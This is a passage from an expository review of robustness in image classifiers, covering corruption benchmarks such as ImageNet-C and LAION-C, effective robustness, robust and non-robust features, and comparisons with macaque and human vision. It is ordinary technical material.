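The first term is the ordinary error and the second grows with the size of the weights. Shrinking the weights makes the model less sensitive to changes in x, but beyond some point it also makes the predictions worse. But this trade-off disappeared when Mehrabi and colleagues used a linear rule to separate two Gaussian clusters and measured changes with the ℓ2 norm.

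Pixel distance is a poor measure of the shifts that people care about. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 image by a fifth of the full scale usually leaves the object easy to recognise, but the change has an ℓ2 size of about 78, whereas the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows at most 6.1. A ball large enough to include ordinary lighting changes would also include perturbations that hide or replace the object while keeping its label, and no network could classify those images correctly. Wasserstein guarantees in pixel space are therefore of little use for shifts such as fog or drawings, so researchers test for these directly.

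### Test sets of corrupted images

The best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by corrupting ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 types of corruption, from four groups:

- noise, such as the speckle of a photograph taken in low light;
- blur, such as that from a moving camera;
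- weather, namely snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness;
- digital changes, such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, and the score is an average over them, not the worst case.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, the corruption error is

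CE_c = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error is the mean over all 15 corruption types, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 76.7, with 66 for fog and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

These scores also depend on how accurate a model is on clean images. ResNet-50 makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but 45% fewer on clean ones (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score from the errors that corruption adds to the clean error rate. On this measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets.

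ImageNet-C only works as a test if its corruptions are new to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them, and cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds. Training on similar images can still inflate the scores. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding that some training methods designed to improve robustness worked only because their altered images resembled those in ImageNet-C.

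### New photographs, drawings and outlines

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift "natural" only if it is between sets of unmodified images, so fog added by an algorithm is a synthetic shift. One of their tests, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure as closely as possible. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar kinds of objects in a variety of scenes. Two more use video and score a network by its worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person.

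Other test sets change the medium in which objects are depicted. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Sketches remove most of the colour and texture. Silhouettes leave only the outline, so they test whether a network can recognise an object from its shape alone.

The choice of test images can also affect the results. ImageNet-A contains only downloaded, labelled photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among better networks. Much of this pattern comes from selecting images that a network of ResNet-50's quality gets wrong.

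### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on standard images usually does better on shifted images too, so accuracy on shifted images does not by itself measure robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points rather than 5.

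To separate the two properties, they tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They plotted accuracy on the standard test against accuracy on each shifted test, and fitted a line to the 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with standard accuracy a, then

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

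The line is straight after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy a with log(a / (1 − a)) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNetV2 and very close for ObjectNet. Networks from AlexNet to much newer designs fell along the same line, so most of the improvement on these tests came from higher accuracy in general.

A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted images. Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 63% for a network with a standard accuracy of 75%, and 52% for one with 65%. If a new method takes a network on the line from 75% standard and 63% shifted accuracy to 65% and 55%, its effective robustness is +3 points, but its shifted accuracy has fallen by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness. A useful method should make both effective and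 relative robustness positive.

Most techniques that helped with synthetic corruptions gave no effective robustness on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception, though the gains were small. Among the more accurate networks, the highest effective robustness scores included +2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and +1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. A large training set was not enough by itself, since a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

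Effective robustness depends on which networks set the baseline, and ImageNet is used as the familiar test for every network. This choice makes sense for networks trained only on ImageNet. Effective robustness is harder to interpret for a network trained on a large part of the web, because that network may have seen many images like those in the "shifted" test.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on web images. When they searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of these corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures. A high ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't show whether a network such as CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, can generalise to new corruptions or was already trained on blurred and compressed photographs.

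Li and colleagues built their replacement, LAION-C, from six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Each distortion also tests an ability that matters for recognition, such as combining information from the whole image or coping with uneven light. The researchers applied each one at five intensities to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", which gave about 131,000 images. They set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or one standard network did no better than chance.

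To check that enough information survived, they took a large network trained on two billion web images and ImageNet, and trained it further on distorted images. Its accuracy rose sharply:

| Distortion | Effect on the image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
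| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers parts of the image with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distortions are therefore difficult but not impossible to handle, although Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network used cues that people would not. The experiment also shows that a test of this kind easily loses its value, because LAION-C's distortions are no longer unfamiliar once a network has trained on them.

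It is harder to establish whether LAION-C is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues note that networks score lower on it than on a matching version of ImageNet-C, but images can be difficult to classify without being unfamiliar. Better evidence comes from the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in a network's representation. LAION-C's distance from LAION's images was about 70, and ImageNet-C's was about 40. These distances use a CLIP network's representation, so they measure unfamiliarity as one web-trained network encodes it.

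The problem is worse for people, who have no fixed training set to compare with a test. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose ranking distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy. Their score is

Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted images − mean accuracy on undistorted images) / (standard deviation on undistorted images)

with all accuracies on the logit scale. They applied it to 65 distorted conditions from existing experiments and sorted the results into four groups, from nearly normal images to ones that people classify no better than chance. The score puts blur, noise and low contrast on a common scale, and researchers can use it to leave out images that contain too little information for anyone. However, it measures difficulty instead of novelty. A photograph of a dark room may be hard to make out even though everyone has seen dark rooms.

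### Does adversarial training help with other shifts?

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst distribution in a small Wasserstein ball, but it has given mixed results on shifts outside the ball, even for small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, which encourages similar outputs for an image and its perturbed version. Although other researchers had already broken this defence with stronger attacks, the network's predictions were much steadier than usual across short sequences in which an image gradually shifted, tilted or changed in brightness.

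Results on video frames were less favourable. On the two video tests of Taori and colleagues, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They classified fewer of the worst frames correctly than similar networks without adversarial training, even though they were less sensitive to the differences between frames.

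For larger corruptions, the effect of adversarial training depends on the type of corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Dong Yin and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks more accurate under noise and most kinds of blur, but less accurate under fog and low contrast. The paper's proposed explanation is that the training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, while fog and low contrast weaken the broad patterns. If that is right, adversarial training could make a network like B in the fog example more like A.

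Robustness to corruptions does not make a network robust to adversarial attacks. Standard networks trained on web images now handle most of ImageNet-C but still fail under white-box attacks.

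## What makes a representation robust and useful

Robust accuracy and effective robustness both score a system's final answers. Physiologists usually record from neurons partway through the visual system, so comparing brains with networks also requires defining robustness for the representation at a single stage.

### Units, populations and decisions

A small change to an image may alter the response of one unit, the pattern of responses across the population, or the decision read out from that pattern. These effects can differ greatly in size.

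Take a representation with 100 units, and measure each unit's response in standard deviations across ordinary images. A readout gives every unit a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 1, so the weight vector has unit length. If an image change shifts the responses by Δr₁ to Δr₁₀₀, then

shift in the readout = 0.1Δr₁ + 0.1Δr₂ + … + 0.1Δr₁₀₀

| Change in the units | Distance the population moves (ℓ2) | Shift in the readout |
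|---|---|---|
| One unit rises by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every unit rises by 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the units rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit rises by 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter recording from a single unit would easily notice a shift of one standard deviation, although it hardly affects the decision. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations could be hard to distinguish from the unit's usual variability, but if all the units shift by this amount, the effect on the readout is ten times as large. When the units vary independently across images, the readout has a standard deviation of 1, so shifting it by 1 is enough to reverse many decisions.

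Stable units are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stable decisions. A stable population does protect decisions that are far enough from the boundary. If the readout weights have unit length, the readout can't shift by more than the distance the population response moves, so a decision further than that from the boundary won't change. But the population response can also move a long way without affecting a particular decision, if it moves in a direction that doesn't change the readout.

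Guo and colleagues found that small image changes could greatly alter the responses of IT sites. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) assumed that these changes had not fooled the monkeys, and inferred that IT does not represent an object's category with just a few neurons. They argued that the sensitivity of the sites implies nothing about the robustness of primate perception as a whole. This claim is a little too strong. Sensitive sites would matter if one image change moved many of them in a direction that the readout uses, and attacks designed for one site at a time cannot show whether such a change exists.

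### Why robustness is not enough

A representation that responds identically to every image is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its response, but it is useless for recognition. Halving all of a representation's responses also halves the effect of every perturbation, but later neurons could cancel this by doubling their weights. Sensitivity to perturbations is therefore meaningful only relative to how much the responses vary from image to image.

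In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) require a robust feature to vary significantly across the dataset as well as resist perturbations, which rules out a constant representation. They also prove a limit on how robust any function that varies this much can be. The limit depends on how the images are spread out under the chosen distance measure.

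A representation can vary between photographs and be robust without being useful. Average brightness differs a lot between photographs, and a perturbation with a budget of 4/255 can change it by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its standard deviation across photographs is 0.15, that is a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation, so average brightness is quite robust. But it is almost no help in telling whether a photograph contains a dog or a chair.

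The definition has to include usefulness. One way to measure usefulness is to fit a simple readout to the representation and test what it can recover on images not used in the fitting. The readout must be simple because an unlimited one would recover at least as much from the retina as from IT.

A representation is also more useful if it supports new readouts for tasks that did not shape it. A representation with one unit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where only the correct unit responds, would be ideal for classifying images into those categories. But no readout could use it to judge an object's size or to tell apart two cars of the same category.

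### Predicting human recognition from IT

Simple readouts are a reasonable choice for IT because they predict how well people recognise objects. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) gave 104 people 64 recognition tests. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds and showed an object on an unrelated natural background. Participants chose among eight categories, eight cars or eight faces, depending on the test. The tests also differed in how much the objects varied in position, size and angle.

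The researchers scored each test with a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 2 means 84.1% correct where guessing gives 50%, and a d′ of 0.5 means 59.9%. People's average d′ was 3.46 on the categories, 1.49 on the cars and 0.50 on the faces.

Majaj and colleagues also recorded from sites in IT and V4 while two macaques looked at images from the same set. They trained readouts on the responses to some of the images, used the responses to the others to calculate a predicted d′ for each test, and checked whether the predicted d′ was lower on the tests that people found harder. An individual's scores typically had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the whole group's. Weighted sums of the firing rates at 128 IT sites predicted the group's scores about as well as an individual's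 scores did.

No readout from V4, pixels, a model of V1 or the computer-vision programs of the time came close to matching human scores. Adding more V4 sites would not have solved the problem, because V4 readouts did poorly when the objects varied a lot, as Yamins and colleagues had found, but better than people on some tests where the objects varied little. In a control experiment with every object at the centre of the image, the correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

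More elaborate readouts of IT brought no improvement. Majaj and colleagues tried dividing the 100-millisecond window into finer intervals, preserving the correlations between sites on individual trials, and using face-selective sites only for face tests.

Scores from the recorded sites followed the same pattern as human scores but were lower. By extrapolation, about 529 sites would reach the human level if each response were averaged over many showings of an image. But people see an image only once, and each site picks up several neurons. Accounting for both raised the estimate to about 60,000 single neurons, out of roughly 10 million that send signals from IT to other areas.

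With so many neurons, a small change in all of them can shift a decision far more than a large change in one. In a readout with 60,000 equal weights and unit length, each weight is about 0.004, so moving one neuron by a standard deviation shifts the readout by only 0.004. Moving every neuron by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction shifts it by about 24. Real weights are unequal and IT neurons are correlated, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

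Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, tested the link between IT and behaviour more stringently. They combined this link with a model of how visual experience changes individual IT neurons to predict how such experience changes people's recognition of objects.

Still, Majaj and colleagues predicted people's average accuracy on each test, not which images they would get wrong. They compared monkey neurons with human choices, assuming that monkeys and people find the same tests hard. They also didn't test adversarially perturbed images, and a readout that matches people on ordinary images might respond quite differently to perturbed ones.

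### Robust and non-robust features

Usefulness and robustness can also be defined for each feature separately. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. They scale it to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the dataset, which excludes constants. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1,

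usefulness of f = E [ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness of f = E [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful if its average agreement with the label is above zero, and robustly useful if that average stays above zero after the worst allowed perturbation of every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

Suppose feature A is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a perturbation can push it by at most 0.2 towards the wrong label, its robust usefulness is 0.4. Feature B matches the label on 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9, but a perturbation can push it by up to 1.5. Its robust usefulness is −0.6, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours B.

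Ilyas and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples arise because image datasets contain many features like B. For example, a faint pattern's strength might differ by 0.1 between two categories and vary by only 0.01 within each. The pattern separates the categories almost perfectly, but a perturbation of size 0.1 can replace one category's pattern with the other's. This would also explain why robust networks are less accurate on clean images, since adversarial training stops them from using features that are predictive on those images.

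To test the idea, they built a training set that contained mainly the features used by a robust CIFAR-10 network. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the layer below the classifier responded to it almost as it did to x:

minimise over x_r: ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

Here g(x) is that layer's representation of x. The new image x_r kept the label of x. Features that the robust network ignored should have stayed as they were in the unrelated starting image, so they would be useless for learning the label.

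A new network trained on these images without adversarial training had good accuracy on normal test images and kept a substantial part of it under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images from a standard network's representation instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Many of those images still looked like the unrelated images they were made from, an early sign that images can have similar representations in a network but look different to people.

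Their other experiment used images that looked mislabelled. For example, they added a small perturbation to a photograph of a dog so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
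|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random category, and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed category for each original one, and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed categories is more convincing, despite its lower scores. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shapes will classify real dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The new network could only have learned to recognise real cats from what the perturbations added. In the random version, the perturbations might also have slightly strengthened some robust features, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from this.

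Non-robust features may also explain transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

### What later work changed

Some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network could not learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Removing every non-robust feature from the training images might therefore still leave a network open to attack.

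It is also unclear what non-robust features are. They could be patterns unrelated to the object, such as artefacts of data collection. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These parts predict the category well but cover few pixels and are easy to alter. On this view, networks and people may use the same parts of an object but differ greatly in how much they rely on each.

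*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a version of the transfer test, checking whether networks can also learn good representations from non-robust features by other methods, as they can from natural ones. Non-robust features were much less useful for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. The relabelled images show that these features can support one classification task, but the self-supervised result suggests that they contribute little to a representation meant for many tasks.

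Other researchers think adversarial vulnerability may come from superposition, in which a representation holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have independent directions. For example, three features, A, B and C, can be stored in two dimensions as equal arrows 120 degrees apart. The arrows add up to zero, so lowering B and C by one unit each produces the same point as raising A by one unit, and no readout can tell the two changes apart. With thousands of overlapping features, an attacker could make many tiny changes that together imitate a large change in one of them.

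In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition. The ResNet18 result therefore doesn't establish whether superposition makes the network vulnerable or whether adversarial training reduces superposition and vulnerability separately.

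The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and the remaining features overlap less because there are fewer of them to store. On synthetic data where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### A smoothness test for neural populations

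A population code is smooth if similar images always evoke similar patterns of activity. Experimenters cannot compute gradients for a brain, but they can measure how a population's responses vary across many images. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019) derived a test of smoothness from this variation.

The test uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in the space of responses along which the population varies most across images, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The list of variances is called the eigenspectrum. In many recordings it roughly follows a power law:

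variance of component n ∝ n^(−α)

If the exponent α is 1, the hundredth component has a hundredth of the variance of the first, and if α is 0.5, it has a tenth. Later components tend to represent finer details of the image, so a small α means that fine detail accounts for much of the population's activity. This makes the code efficient, because the neurons' responses are less redundant, but also more sensitive to small changes in the image.

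Stringer and colleagues proved that for images that vary along d dimensions, a smooth code needs

α > 1 + 2/d

The case d = 1 shows where this comes from. Let the images vary only in the angle of a grating, and let component n of the response rise and fall n times as the angle goes through its full range. A component that oscillates n times as fast has a slope n times as steep for the same size, so it adds n² times its variance to the squared sensitivity of the population. With variances of n^(−α), the total is proportional to

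1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/1. When the images vary along more dimensions, many components can fit before any of them has to oscillate fast, so the minimum exponent is lower. Natural images vary along so many dimensions that the minimum is close to 1.

In recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1, with about 2,800 natural images, the power-law exponent was almost exactly 1. Natural images have a power law of their own, but the exponent persisted after the researchers removed that pattern from the images, so it did not simply reflect image statistics. They concluded that the representation in mouse V1 is as detailed as it can be while staying smooth.

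Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed these recordings and found that the original method of separating signal from noise underestimates the exponent. With a corrected method, the spectrum followed two power laws. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives their exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest. The bound concerns the later components, so mouse V1 still satisfies it, but V1 is not at the limit and represents less fine detail than Stringer and colleagues believed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* also reports power laws in human brain scans, over nearly four orders of magnitude.

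Passing the test rules out unlimited sensitivity, but a population that passes may still not be robust to perturbations within a fixed pixel budget, because a smooth response can be very steep. The proof also concerns infinitely many components, whereas a real population has a finite number of neurons, so its total sensitivity is always finite. Finally, the exponent alone is not enough to determine whether a perturbation changes the population response in a direction that affects a readout.

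### Robust networks and the spectrum of macaque V1

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, applied the test to macaques and networks. The exponent for macaque V1 was close to 1, but the recordings covered only 166 neurons, and Kong and colleagues note that the exponent might change with a larger sample.

Kong and colleagues then compared standard and robust versions of two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. In both, the robust version had higher exponents across its layers, which brought it closer to V1. The improvement was small, and the robust networks' exponents were still far below 1. The true gap between the networks and V1 may be larger, because the study analysed the neurons with the method that Pospisil and Pillow later criticised. If that method underestimated the exponent, it would affect only the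 macaque figure, because the networks' responses have no noise to remove.

Across 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, the exponent predicted robustness poorly. Its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation, and even this depended on the regression method used to choose which layer of each network to compare with V1. Robust networks generally had higher exponents than standard networks of the same design, but differences between designs seem to affect the exponent in ways unrelated to robustness.

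A network's robustness was more closely correlated with how well it predicted the responses of V1 neurons, at 0.77. One reason may be the scale of the patterns its units prefer. Kong and colleagues showed the networks striped patches and found that many units in standard networks responded most to the finest stripes, which few macaque V1 neurons prefer. Robust networks had fewer such units, though still more than macaque V1. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail. It does not prove that ignoring fine detail makes macaque V1 robust, since the study compared networks with neurons and did not perturb the images shown to the monkeys.

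A steeper spectrum does not indicate a better model in every visual area. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* reports that networks whose variance is spread over more dimensions tend to predict cortical responses better, most clearly in high-level areas such as IT. Monkey V1 was the exception, perhaps because the images in that dataset were simple synthetic textures. The number of dimensions that gave the best predictions also seemed to rise from V1 to V2 and from V4 to IT, so a spectrum that suits V1 may be too steep for the areas that support recognition.

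## The argument that primate vision proves robustness possible

A network labels the altered panda image a gibbon, while a person still sees a panda. Many researchers infer that robust vision must be possible, because primates have it. Guo and colleagues describe a general belief that primate vision is the "gold standard" of robust perception, and that networks would become robust if they imitated its neural representations.

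Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compare this reasoning with that of early object recognition engineers, who believed that a machine could recognise objects because the brain could. They argue that if the brain resists some class of adversarial perturbations, a similar mechanism should be possible in a machine. They add that if perturbations can fool the brain too, security researchers should perhaps aim for systems that stay secure even though parts of them are not robust.

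Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People still give the right category when a perturbation makes a network give a wrong one.
2. These perturbations test people as severely as they test networks.
3. The right category does not depend on what people say about the altered image.
4. If people's answers are stable, the representations behind them are stable too.
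5. Therefore, a network with the same representations would be robust.

### What people seem to resist

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that people still see the right category when an image is changed very slightly. They changed each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made a standard ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the "crocodile conjecture". They reason that people recognise objects largely by shape, and that tiny changes to pixels cannot alter an object's outline much.

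People misjudge visual illusions and ambiguous drawings, such as the one that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that these are not adversarial examples, because each depends on a particular picture, while adversarial perturbations exist for almost any image a network can classify.

Wichmann and Geirhos accept that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, and they describe an experiment that would prove them wrong. Participants would look straight at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

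The conjecture rules out only extreme vulnerability, in which a tiny change can turn any image into any category. Every error lowers robust accuracy, so people could score much lower by confusing similar animals and still never mistake bananas for a crocodile. Robust networks also partly resist such changes. If a network keeps the right label for half of its test images under every perturbation of up to 4/255, then no change of 0.01 can make it label any of those images a crocodile.

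### Unequal access to networks and brains

The usual attacks need gradients, which researchers cannot get from a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that a person's answers to the same image vary and depend on what the person has just seen. Researchers can therefore test people only with transfer attacks, which may badly underestimate a system's vulnerability. For example, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues seemed almost immune to perturbations computed on a standard network, but not to those computed on the robust network itself.

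The best-known evidence for human robustness comes from that weaker kind of test. The ostrich, panda and banana examples all used perturbations computed on standard networks, which often fail to affect other networks too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compared perturbations across several models of the visual system, with a budget of 3/255. Perturbations computed on standard networks strongly affected the network they came from but only weakly affected the rest, while those computed on robust networks transferred reliably. A person who still sees a panda in the altered image may therefore have shown no more resistance than an unrelated network would.

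Recordings from neurons have the same limitation. Guo and colleagues attacked network units using exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts. For sites in monkey IT, they had to use an imperfect model of those sites, which they refitted as new recordings came in. The effect of their smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved. They therefore treat the sensitivity they measured as a lower bound on what a white-box attack would find.

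Some perturbations may not reach the parts of the brain that recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the perturbation in the panda image is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Other changes may appear on the screen but be too fine or too faint for the eye to detect. These limits protect people from some perturbations, but similar limits would not protect a network for long. If an engineer blurred every image before the network received it, an attacker who knew about the blur could compute perturbations that survive it. Elsayed and colleagues computed such perturbations by placing a model of the eye's blur in front of their networks, so that the perturbations would still work on people.

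This makes years without a successful attack on human vision weaker evidence of robustness than they would be for a network whose weights anyone could download, but it does not show that people are vulnerable.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Without access to a person's gradients, one might still try to infer their errors on adversarial images from their ordinary errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make this inference for networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, arguing that if a classifier misclassifies even a few randomly noisy images, we should expect small adversarial perturbations to exist.

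Take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Suppose the classifier then errs on a fraction μ of the noisy versions. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its distance from the original photograph is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area below it. The formula is simple because only one component of the noise matters, the part at right angles to the boundary. That component has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The total length of the noise, by contrast, is about σ√n for n pixel values, so it grows with the size of the image.

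For a 224 by 224 colour image and noise of 0.1 per value:

- the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39;
- at an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is only 0.23 away.

The nearest error is thus nearly 170 times closer than a typical noisy image. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image more than seven times as much as is needed to reach that error. Making the classifier more accurate in noise moves the boundary only slightly farther away, to 0.48 with one error in a million and 0.60 with one in a billion. To move a flat boundary beyond 6.1, the ℓ2 size of the usual ImageNet budget, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

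Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to networks' nearest errors quite well, even though it assumes a flat boundary and networks' boundaries are not flat. On the panda photograph, noise of 0.08 per value made an ImageNet network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for a robust CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than it predicted.

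A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy images, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the result should apply to people as well as networks, since people also make mistakes when noise is strong enough. If someone errs on 1% of images with noise of σ = 0.1 per value, at least half of those noisy images are within 0.23 of an image that person would get wrong.

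However, the theorem concerns distances from the noisy images, while the argument about primate vision concerns distances from the clean photograph. Suppose a hypothetical observer errs only when the total change is longer than 38.96. Random noise of 0.1 per value varies little in length, so most noisy images fall just under this limit and about 1% exceed it. This observer has the same 1% error rate, and most noisy images are very close to an error, but no change shorter than 38.96 can cause a mistake on the clean photograph. People are not like this, since a change half that long can replace the object altogether. But the example shows that errors in noise do not by themselves imply that people have adversarial examples close to clean photographs. That inference requires the boundary between correct responses and errors to be at least roughly flat, and nobody has measured the shape of this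 boundary in humans.

Another difficulty in applying the theorem to people is that it assumes a fixed set of images that the observer gets wrong, whereas a person may recognise a noisy image once and fail the next time. A participant who pressed the wrong key on 1% of trials, regardless of the image, would appear to have a boundary 0.23 away even though none existed.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid this problem with a thought experiment. A person in a room labels each picture once, or leaves it unlabelled, and a computer stores the answer and repeats it if the same picture returns, so together they form a fixed classifier. Dai and Gifford assume that the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, since most possible images look like static. For 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, their bound implies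 that over 99% of the images the person would label lie within an ℓ2 distance of 6.3 from an image the person would leave unlabelled.

That is almost exactly the usual ImageNet budget, but the result covers all possible images. Photographs are such a tiny share of these that every photograph ever taken could be in the remaining 1%.

### The standard for a right answer

The claim that people still put an altered image in the right category requires a standard for which category is right. Elsayed and colleagues note that if the right label is whatever people say about the altered image, adversarial examples for people are impossible by definition. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but an altered photograph is harder to judge because it no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use the label people gave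 the original image and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class.

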